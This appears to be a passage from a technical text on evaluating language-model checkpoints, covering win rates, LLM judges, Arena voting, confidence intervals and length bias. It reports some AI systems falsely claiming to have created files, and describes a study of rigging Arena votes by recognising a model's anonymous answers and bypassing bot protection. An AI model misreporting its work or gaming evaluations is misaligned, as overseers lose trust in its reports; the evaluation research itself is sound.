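
It is usually better to choose a baseline about as strong as the checkpoints, such as the last released version of the model. When the checkpoints become much stronger than the baseline, the team has to pick a new one and compare the older checkpoints with it too, because win rates against different opponents can't be compared directly. A new baseline may also change the ranking of the checkpoints, not only the gaps between their win rates.

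### Comparing two checkpoints directly

If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, a team could calculate the odds of A beating B without comparing them directly, by dividing A's odds of beating the baseline by B's odds of beating the same baseline. In practice, this calculation can miss large differences between A and B.

Suppose the judge gives clear verdicts on 100 prompts, and the baseline's answer is better than both checkpoints' answers on 60 of them and worse than both on the other 40. Both checkpoints have a win rate of 40%, so the formula implies that they are equally good. But A's answer may be better than B's on 70 of the 100 prompts. If B's poem for the retiring colleague is terrible and A's is merely dull, both lose to a baseline that wrote a good poem, so only the direct comparison between A and B counts A's improvement.

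A judge that gives probabilities reduces this problem, because a dull poem should get a higher probability of beating the good one than a terrible poem does. The problem remains if the judge gives both a probability close to zero.

Comparing two checkpoints directly is the most relevant test for choosing between them. A fixed baseline is more useful for tracking a long training run, because each new checkpoint needs only one set of comparisons.

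### Position bias

LLM judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge adds b to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, and A's true advantage over B is d. Then

P(A wins when shown first) = sigmoid(d + b)

P(A wins when shown second) = sigmoid(d − b).

If A's true win rate is 60%, d is 0.41. With a bias of b = 1 towards the first answer, A wins 80% of comparisons when it always comes first and 36% when it always comes second. The average over the two orders is 58%. With a stronger bias, b = 2, the average falls to 54%. Balancing the order therefore keeps the bias from favouring either checkpoint, but the bias still pulls the measured win rate towards 50%.

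AlpacaEval picks the order of the two answers at random for each instruction. This needs only one judgment per prompt, and over many prompts each model comes first about half the time. Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it balances the positions exactly and shows how often the judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places. If the verdict changes on a third of the prompts, either position decided those verdicts or the judge is inconsistent for some other reason.

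*AlpaGasus* (2023) compared a model trained on a filtered dataset with one trained on the full set. A judge such as GPT-4 rated the two models' answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, then rated them again in the opposite order. The filtered model won a prompt if it won in both orders, or won in one and drew in the other. A win in one order and a loss in the other counted as a tie.

### Counting ties

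Ties can come from conflicting verdicts like these, or from a judge or voter who sees no difference. Suppose A wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 55%, while dropping ties gives 60%.

The first figure is A's average result over all prompts, and the second is its average over only the prompts that didn't end in a tie. Dropping ties makes a small improvement look larger, especially when the two checkpoints come from the same training run and many of their answers are nearly identical. Reporting the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers compute either figure.

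If a judge isn't allowed to report a tie, its choice between two equally good answers is partly arbitrary. Over many prompts, these choices should split evenly between the checkpoints unless the judge systematically prefers one checkpoint's style.

### When the judge changes

Many teams use an LLM judge hosted by another company, which can update or withdraw it. *OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes a system that lets a language model work through long tasks on its own, reports an example. In March 2026, a run of the system scored 80.39% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge. By July that judge was no longer available in the evaluation environment, and the same run scored 77.27% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

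The new judge was stricter. For example, it checked whether files existed instead of accepting the system's claims, and it inspected screenshots for missing content. It also recognised a few partial successes that the old judge had missed. Both judges graded tasks rather than comparing pairs of chat answers, and the results come from one run. But a team that scored one checkpoint with the old judge and the next with the new one could have mistaken the 3-point drop caused by the change of judge for a decline in the model.

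The safe course is to have the new judge re-evaluate the stored answers of every checkpoint that still matters. Subtracting 3.12 points from all the old scores would be a poor remedy, because a judge that looks for missing files will lower scores much more for models that often claim to have created them than for models that rarely do.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, avoids LLM judges wherever code can check the result, partly because a judge that changes between releases could change the agents' ranking without anyone noticing. It does use LLM judges for a small set of tasks with creative or perceptual results, such as rendered scenes and music production, for which it has no objective reference. Most chat answers also lack an objective reference.

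A team can keep a copy of an open-weight reward model or LLM judge and score checkpoints with it for years, which may not be possible with a model it accesses through an API. As the checkpoints improve, though, a frozen judge may no longer detect the mistakes they still make. Reflection AI recalibrates its pairwise judge against fresh human labels for this kind of reason, but each recalibration creates a new judge, so older checkpoints need to be compared again.

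The judge's prompt is also part of the measurement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces the prompt of Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark that compares pairs of answers. The judge must first write its own answer, then compare both assistants' answers with it and correct any mistakes, before considering whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. Deleting the word "concise" would probably change which answers the same judge model picks as winners, so a team should record the judge's prompt and version with every win rate.

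### Benchmarks with LLM judges

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) named AlpacaEval, WildBench, MixEval and Arena-Hard among the most popular automatic benchmarks. Their developers all justified the results by citing a high correlation with Arena's human votes. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard-Auto still appeared in research papers in 2025.

Public benchmarks make it easier to compare results from different laboratories, but a team choosing between its own checkpoints needs this less. The team can use the same procedure with newer prompts and more suitable opponents, as Reflection AI did for Beam.

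### How Arena collects votes

Arena replaces the fixed prompts and the LLM judge with visitors to a website. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until one model is clearly better (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Arena reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

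Visitors only have to say which answer they prefer. The founders chose this format because getting so many people to apply the same grading standard would be hard. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. 77% of the conversations were in English, and the rest were in more than 100 other languages. By 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes.

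Visitors to Arena keep writing new prompts, so developers can't train on a fixed list of test questions. But the mix of prompts also changes. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into comparisons between two random models. Votes from these comparisons have counted towards the rankings since May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The comparisons include more long queries, hard prompts and coding than the site's ordinary ones.

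### From votes to scores

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model that gives each chat model one score. As with a reward model, only differences between scores matter, but the arbitrary constant added to the scores is the same across the leaderboard instead of varying by prompt.

Because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, the fit can also rank models that have never met.

Arena shows new and leading models more often, so some pairs of models appear more than others. To keep these pairs from dominating the scores, the fit weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. This weighting makes the scores less precise, and Arena's confidence intervals widened when it improved the weighting in July 2025.

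Human voters have position biases too. In the comparisons that started as direct chats, Arena found that visitors favoured the model on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. For the first, the formula becomes

log-odds that the left model wins = score(left) − score(right) + γ × d,

where d is 1 if the comparison began as a direct chat and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates γ from the votes, so the left model's unearned advantage goes into γ and not into its score. Arena uses the same method for style control, which adds terms for length and formatting.

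Each score has a confidence interval that reflects the limited number of votes. Chiang and colleagues compute these intervals with a method that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case, the scores are the best approximation possible with one number per model, but they may mispredict particular match-ups.

### Converting points to win probabilities

Arena reports scores on a scale where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. If two models' scores differ by D points, the higher-ranked one should win with probability

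P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D / 400)).

One unit of log-odds equals about 174 points. Some useful values are:

| Lead in Arena points | Win probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 18 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) publishes Arena's weekly tables with intervals and vote counts. In the week ending 18 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the text ranking with 1525 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507. The 18-point gap means voters should prefer Argon's answer about 52.6% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

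The top of the ranking had changed by late November. The table combines the scores with the intervals and vote counts in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for 23 to 29 November. Brackets show the reasoning setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Arena score | Votes | Probability that Gemini 4 Carbon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
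| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |

Carbon's lead over Argon is smaller than its uncertainty. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the lead is 7 ± 11 points, which corresponds to a win probability between 49.4% and 52.6%. The same calculation for the October leaders, Argon and Opus 5.5, gives a lead of 18 ± 12 points, or a win probability between 50.9% and 54.3%. Argon's lead was therefore probably real, but most users would hardly have noticed it.

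Arena's founding paper proposes that a model's rank be one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Under this rule, the first four models in the November table would share first place. Arena, called LMArena at the time, later decided to give every model its own rank by score and to show next to it the range of ranks that the intervals allow.

### Why developers can't put every checkpoint to a vote

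Scores this precise require thousands of votes per model. Carbon had an interval of ± 10 points after 4,255 votes. Giving ten checkpoints about as many votes each would take more than 42,000 votes, and the difference between any two would still have an uncertainty of about 14 points. A 14-point gap is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 52% win rate, and successive checkpoints may well be closer than that.

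Votes also take time to arrive. In early 2024 Arena received 1,000 to 2,000 a day across all its models. It has grown since then, but a developer would still have to make every checkpoint available to the public and wait for the results while training continued. Dubois and colleagues rule out live human voting for model development because of its cost. An LLM judge can evaluate responses to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions whenever a new checkpoint is ready.

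Developers can enter some unreleased models in Arena, and they often test several before a launch. According to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site runs these models under anonymous labels, collects at least 1,000 votes for each and gives the results to the developer privately. Every comparison must include at least one publicly available model, so two unreleased checkpoints are never compared directly. The developer has to infer which is better from their scores against other models, on different prompts from different visitors.

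Arena also sells evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid service for laboratories and businesses reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026. The company therefore earns money from some of the developers it ranks. It has published its scoring code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work.

A developer therefore relies on an LLM judge or a reward model for most checkpoints, and may hire people to compare a few finalists. These annotators can compare two checkpoints directly on the same prompts, which Arena's rules don't allow for unreleased models.

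### The quality of the votes

Chiang and colleagues report that Arena's votes agree well with those of expert raters. Zhao and colleagues are more sceptical and consider three kinds of unreliable vote: random clicks from visitors who don't care, votes meant to promote a particular model, and honest votes on questions where people's tastes differ.

To measure the effect of careless voting, one study replaced some of 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st. Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

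Although these moves look large, they don't show that careless voters favour particular models. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%, and the better model still wins on average. One model went up and another went down, as chance would produce where many models have similar scores. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data, so their positions rested on relatively few votes.

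Deliberate manipulation is more serious because all the false votes push in the same direction. When the researchers gave 10% of the votes to a chosen model, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 rose from 36th place to 29th and Llama-2-7b-chat from 21st to 17th. An attacker has to recognise which model wrote an anonymous answer, but a developer can do this for its own model by checking whether the model was likely to produce that text. For the three models tested, this method identified at least 91% of their answers and wrongly attributed to them no more than about 13% of other answers. In October 2024 the researchers also used a program to get past the live site's bot protection and send 100 queries. They cast only tie votes to avoid distorting the ranking.

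Arena has since strengthened its filters. In July 2025 it tightened its limit on votes from the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also improved its detection of conversations in which visitors try to identify a model. In September 2025 it started removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena doesn't report in its changelog how well these measures would stop a careful attacker who spreads votes over many accounts.

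Honest disagreement is harder to filter out. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to evaluate answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across four pairs of models and five criteria, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The study was small and deliberately used subjective questions, so it doesn't represent all Arena prompts, but it suggests that removing voters who disagree with others would discard many sincere opinions.

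If voters split evenly on a question because each answer suits different people, the split is a correct result. Such questions become a problem when they make up most of the data and hide differences between models on harder questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to prompts that distinguish between models. Since November 2025, Arena has published an Expert leaderboard alongside its overall ranking, using only the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most specific knowledge and reasoning.

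## When the two measures disagree, and how many prompts settle it

The same reward model scores can favour different checkpoints depending on how a team summarises them. Suppose checkpoints A and B answer the same ten prompts. A's answers all score 1.0. B's answers score 1.2 on eight prompts and −1.5 on the other two, where it made up a tenancy law and failed to address the user's question. B wins 80% of the comparisons, but its mean score is only 0.66, compared with 1.0 for A.

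| Summary | Calculation | Result | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted wins for B | 8 / 10 | 80% | B |
| Mean difference, B minus A | (8 × 0.2 − 2 × 2.5) / 10 | −0.34 | A |
| Average Bradley-Terry win probability for B | (8 × 0.550 + 2 × 0.076) / 10 | 45.5% | A |

Counted wins measure how often B's answer is better, by any margin. The mean difference measures how much better or worse B's answers are on average. The average win probability is the chance that a noisy rater, shown the two answers to one randomly chosen prompt, prefers B's. When B leads by 0.2, this rater would choose B's answer only 55% of the time, and on the two bad prompts the rater would almost always choose A's.

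If the reward model is well calibrated, a human evaluation with one rater per prompt should therefore give B a win rate of about 45.5%. With eleven raters per prompt and a majority vote, B's expected win rate rises to 50.6%, because a majority picks the slightly better answer more reliably than one person does. With a thousand raters, it is nearly 80%. Adding raters per prompt changes what the win rate measures and, in this example, which checkpoint wins.

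The two bad prompts outweigh the other eight in the mean because it averages log-odds, which change more for the same change in probability near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, one policy has both the highest possible mean reward and the highest possible average win probability. Neither A nor B is that policy, so this result doesn't settle the choice between them. A checkpoint that gave B's answers to the eight prompts and A's to the other two would do at least as well as both on all three summaries.

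### Rescaling the scores

The three summaries respond differently when someone changes the numbers without changing the order of the answers to any prompt.

| Change to the scores | Counted wins | Mean difference | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a prompt offset | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multiply all scores by one positive number | unchanged | same sign, different size | can cross 50% |
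| Apply any other increasing transformation | unchanged | can change sign | can cross 50% |

Suppose the team rescales every score below 1.0 so that it is only a fifth as far from 1.0. B's two bad answers now score 0.5 instead of −1.5, and its mean rises to 1.06, ahead of A's 1.00. B still wins eight prompts out of ten. The win count would stay the same even if the team applied a different increasing transformation to each prompt's scores, but rescaling only some prompts can change which checkpoint has the higher mean.

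The average win probability depends on the scale of the scores. If the team triples every score, B's average win probability rises from 45.5% to 51.7%, and with much larger multiples it approaches 80%. Even deciding which checkpoint is ahead by this measure therefore relies on the reward model's calibration.

Comparing mean scores requires assuming that one loss of 2.5 outweighs twelve wins of 0.2 on different prompts. Counting wins avoids such assumptions by ignoring the size of each gap. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that if developers observe only comparisons, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the answers. They evaluate policies by win rate and judge a reward model by how often it picks the wrong winner in a pair.

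Sriraman and Block's argument is strongest when each comparison has a fixed, error-free result. Real raters disagree, and how often they prefer one response gives some indication of the size of the gap, so pairwise data can distinguish a 55% preference from a 92% preference. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that ignoring size also has a drawback. They show that a reward model can make few errors in ordering pairs and still lead to a selection with poor average reward, because those errors may fall where the true difference is large.

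### Score gaps and human choices in 2022

Whether a score gap of 2.5 really corresponds to 92% of human choices has to be tested. Anthropic published an early test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two answers at each turn, and the researchers trained reward models on these choices. They then checked, for each size of score gap, how often workers had chosen the higher-scoring answer in pairs held back from training.

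Reward models trained only on helpfulness choices followed the sigmoid curve very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness choices were slightly underconfident: people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the score gap implied. The data excluded comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference. Including them would probably have brought choices closer to an even split.

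Reward scores matched human preferences less closely for whole checkpoints. The researchers had crowdworkers compare snapshots from a training run, then converted both the workers' choices and the mean rewards on held-out prompts to Arena's point scale. The mean rewards predicted considerably larger gains than the workers' choices showed.

To find the cause, Bai and colleagues scored the workers' own conversations with the snapshots. The change of prompts accounted for a large part of the discrepancy. The held-out prompts were conversations written by other models, and a snapshot added only the last answer, whereas in the workers' conversations the snapshots had written the earlier answers too. On the workers' conversations, counting the reward model's wins gave nearly the same result as averaging its scores. The choice of prompts mattered far more here than the choice between counting wins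 and averaging scores, probably because no snapshot combined many small wins with a few very large losses.

Some of the discrepancy remained. One possible cause is that the reward model overrated answers from a policy trained to maximize its scores. Another is that score gaps may not add up. If one snapshot leads a second by 2 and the second leads a third by 2, people may prefer the first to the third less strongly than a gap of 4 implies. These results come from models with up to 52 billion parameters, trained in 2022, and may not hold for current reward models.

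### When rare failures should decide

B's two bad answers should outweigh its eight small wins if they would really harm the people who receive them. A tenant who cites an invented law could lose a dispute, and better style in other answers doesn't make up for that. If users ask for poems and can easily request another version, occasional failures matter less and the win count is a more reasonable guide.

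The mean gives more weight to large score gaps, but the size of a gap reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, not how harmful the other is. A clumsy opening might produce a large gap because nearly everyone rejects the answer. An answer with a wrong drug dose might lose only 60% of comparisons because many raters don't notice the error. Neither the mean nor the win rate would then reflect how bad the failure is.

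It is safer to define severe failures before looking at the results and to count them separately. The team can then reject a checkpoint that exceeds a set limit on these failures, however many comparisons it wins. Someone should also read the answers behind the largest score gaps, since a score of −1.5 may be the reward model's mistake. Bai and colleagues acknowledged they studied average behaviour and left worst-case behaviour for later work. They suspected that penalising bad answers more heavily than the raw scores do would improve the worst outputs.

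Measuring rare failures requires large samples. If a checkpoint has no severe failures on 500 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. To distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% with reasonable reliability, a team needs about 2,300 prompts if the two checkpoints fail independently. The team can use fewer prompts if they are written to provoke the failure, but it should report those results separately because ordinary users rarely write such prompts.

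### Repeated verdicts from one judge

An LLM judge adds its own noise because it can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. *The Coin Flip Judge* measures this with 29 tasks, including writing, coding and maths. For each task, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same two answers 50 times in random order. They also graded each answer alone 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one for that task.

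| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate on any task | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

Most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. On others, the judge gave the same verdict all 50 times. Some of the verdict changes may come from position bias, because the order of the answers varied. Lowering the judge's temperature to zero cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

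The gaps in the same judges' grades were small and not significant overall, so *The Coin Flip Judge* concludes that pairwise judging can create winners where the answers don't differ in quality. This is plausible for the unstable tasks, but the grades don't prove it. If one set has better answers to some tasks and the other set to the rest, the differences cancel in an overall test. Most grades were also above 9, which left little room for the better answer to score higher. On tasks where a judge chose the same answer 50 times out of 50, it was responding to a difference in either quality or some superficial feature.

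The pairs were deliberately close, and both judges came from OpenAI, so the flip rates may be lower for less evenly matched answers and may differ for other judges. The paper finds that a single verdict matches the majority of all 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, while a majority of 11 matches it about 95% of the time, so it recommends repeated judging. This makes sense when a team needs the right verdict on each pair, for example to build training data. For estimating a win rate over many prompts, using the same number of judgments on new prompts is usually better.

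### Intervals and sample sizes

The standard error of a win rate p from n independent win-or-loss comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. With 805 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.76 percentage points, which gives AlpacaEval's margin of about ±3.5 points, mentioned earlier. A checkpoint that wins 52% of those comparisons could easily be no better than its opponent.

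The standard error of a mean difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The same formula works for averaged win probabilities and for results that count ties as half a win. Both usually vary less than plain wins and losses, so their intervals are narrower. If half of 805 comparisons are ties, the interval shrinks from ±3.5 to ±2.4 points.

When two checkpoints have each been compared with the same baseline, the team should subtract their results prompt by prompt before calculating the standard error. Treating the two win rates as independent gives an interval of ±4.9 points for their difference. If both checkpoints get the same result on 70% of the prompts, the correct interval is about ±3.8 points.

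An interval describes an experiment already done. To plan one, a team has to decide which difference it wants to detect and how often it is willing to miss it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ² ≈ 7.85 × variance / δ²,

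where δ is the difference to detect and the variance is that of the results on single prompts. To distinguish a win rate of 52% from 50%, δ is 0.02 and the variance is 0.25, so n is about 4,900.

Comparing mean scores can take fewer prompts than comparing win rates. Suppose the differences between two checkpoints' scores follow a normal distribution, and A scores higher on 52% of prompts. The mean difference is then about 0.05 standard deviations, and the formula gives about 3,100 prompts. The next table shows the results for other win rates, rounded to two significant figures.

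| True win rate | Prompts needed when counting wins | Prompts needed when averaging normal differences |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 3,100 |
| 55% | 780 | 500 |
| 60% | 190 | 120 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are enough to detect a win rate of 55% but far too few to detect one of 52%.

More prompts won't resolve the disagreement between the win rate and the mean difference in the opening example, because they only make each estimate more precise. If the same pattern held over 500 prompts, B's win rate would be 80% ± 3.5 points and its mean difference −0.34 ± 0.09. Both results would be statistically significant, in opposite directions, so the team would still have to decide which quantity it cares about.

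### Heavy tails

The mean's advantage in the table depends on reward differences being normally distributed. Real differences can have heavy tails, meaning that very large gaps occur much more often than in a normal distribution. For example, an answer that stops halfway, switches language or refuses a harmless request can score many points below the other checkpoint's answer.

Large gaps inflate the variance, and the number of prompts that the mean needs grows in proportion. They hardly affect counted wins, because a loss by 20 points counts the same as a loss by 0.2. Counting depends instead on how many prompts have a gap close to zero, since these are the ones that change sides when one checkpoint improves slightly. For symmetric distributions and small differences,

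prompts needed for the mean / prompts needed for counting ≈ 4 × σ² × f(0)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and f(0) is the height of their distribution's peak. For a normal distribution the ratio is 2/π, or 0.64, which matches the figures above. The following table applies the same calculation to two distributions with heavier tails, again with a true win rate of 52%.

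| Distribution of the differences | Counting wins | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4,900 | 3,100 |
| Normal, but 2% of prompts have ten times the spread | 4,900 | 9,000 |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and longer tails) | 4,900 | 9,400 |

The mean score difference can be more efficient than the win rate, but extreme differences on two prompts in a hundred are enough to reverse that. Capping every difference at, say, ±3 before averaging reduces the problem, but it also removes most of the evidence about severe failures. A team should choose the cap before seeing which checkpoint it benefits.

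### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. To compare two checkpoints, a team can proceed as follows:

1. Store one row per prompt, with both checkpoints' scores and the judge's verdict.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the mean difference, the win rate and any other summary from these rows.
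4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results for each summary as its interval.

The two checkpoints' answers to a prompt must stay in the same row. If the team resampled each checkpoint's scores separately, score differences between prompts would count as noise again, and the interval would usually be too wide.

In the ten-prompt example, about 11% of the resamples contain neither of the two bad prompts (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). B's mean is higher in exactly these resamples, so the 95% interval includes zero, and ten prompts are too few to establish that A's mean is higher. They are also too few to establish that B wins more often, because two equal checkpoints would split at least eight to two, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

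Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, where s/√n gives nearly the same interval. It is more useful for a median, a capped mean or a ratio, whose formulas are less convenient. It can't account for failures missing from the sample. If a checkpoint fails disastrously on one prompt in a thousand, a sample of 500 prompts will contain no such failure about 60% of the time, and then no resample will contain one either.

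### More answers or more prompts

The variance in the sample-size formula comes from two sources. The gap between the checkpoints differs from prompt to prompt, and each checkpoint's answer to the same prompt differs from one run to the next. If each checkpoint answers every prompt K times, the variance becomes

ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B) / K,

where ω² is the variance across prompts of the expected difference, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances among repeated answers. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 to 7.5 percentage points. The extra answers can't reduce ω². With a fixed number of answers, new prompts always reduce the error at least as much, so repeated answers make sense mainly when suitable prompts are scarce.

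Collecting several answers to each question can help a great deal. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, answers to the same question usually vary more than results vary across questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the results and averaging over many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

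Wang also compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using a benchmark of 500 software tasks. One run was ahead throughout, but every comparison used the same tasks, so its consistent lead didn't show whether it would also be ahead on others. A paired bootstrap put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. That is good evidence that the leading run was better over that period, but it doesn't show which of the five checkpoints to ship.

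Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model is always right or always wrong on each question, which triples the variance between questions.

### Related prompts and several checkpoints

All these calculations assume independent prompts. Fifty versions of the landlord letter provide much less information than fifty unrelated requests, because a checkpoint that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. In reading tests with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error can be three times as large as one that ignores the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of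 each question, so it resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Comparing many checkpoints also makes it more likely that one will look better than the baseline by chance. If ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each is judged on its own 805 prompts, the highest win rate will be about 52.7% on average. A team that looks only at the winner will mistake this luck for progress. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

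Testing the apparent winner on a fresh set of prompts gives an estimate free of this selection effect. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a cautious rule to decide how many answers a model should generate before a scorer picks one. They calculate a lower confidence bound on each option's improvement over the original model, with the bounds holding for all options at once, and choose the option with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, they keep the original. A team could apply the same rule to checkpoints and keep the released version until a new one has a lower bound above zero.

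## Correcting for length and style

Larger samples don't remove a judge's systematic preferences. Human voters, LLM judges and reward models all tend to favour longer answers, so a checkpoint can raise its score or win rate with answers that are longer but no better.

### Votes, verdicts and scores

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, sometimes asks users of its chat application to choose between two answers. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other wins 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67% of the time. Ties probably account for most of the remaining 13%.

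Longer answers also tended to win in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment from autumn 2026. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, and visitors voted on pairs of anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

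These figures are correlations, and better models may simply write more. For more direct evidence on LLM judges, Dubois and colleagues had the same version of GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions under different prompts, and compared each set of answers with the model's ordinary ones. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Its knowledge was the same both times, so a team that changed only this line of the prompt could have mistaken the result for a large improvement. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

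A reward model learns the preference for longer answers from its training data. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest if the reward model scores the longer answer 0.24 higher, because a gap of 0.24 corresponds to a 56% chance of winning. The reward model correctly predicts the annotators' choices, and it will add the same bonus to every long answer that a checkpoint writes.

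Researchers recognised this problem early. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2023 study of length in RLHF by Singhal and colleagues, as well as several proposed remedies. In 2023 and 2024, two groups trained reward models to predict an answer's length together with its reward, to separate the two. Another group extended the idea to the implicit reward calculated from the probabilities of a policy trained with DPO. All these remedies change the training, so a team that uses someone else's reward model or judge can only correct the results afterwards.

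In 2026, one of the agents in RSI Arena still used a reward model to choose between checkpoints, although the agent's own tests showed that the reward model agreed with human votes only about as well as answer length did.

### The regression in length-controlled AlpacaEval

To correct AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For tested model m, baseline b and instruction x, it predicts

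P(m beats b) = sigmoid(θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh(L / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ).

The three parts inside the sigmoid are the model, length and instruction terms:

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in strength between the two models, as in a Bradley-Terry model.
- L is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The fitted coefficient φ shows how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length.
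- γₓ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b how strongly that difficulty affects this comparison. The baseline may be much better at code than at poems, for example, and without this term such differences would add noise to the other estimates.

The tanh function limits the effect of length. It is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. A length difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995. An answer that is already far longer than the one it is compared with therefore gains almost nothing from more length.

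The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average over x of sigmoid(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ).

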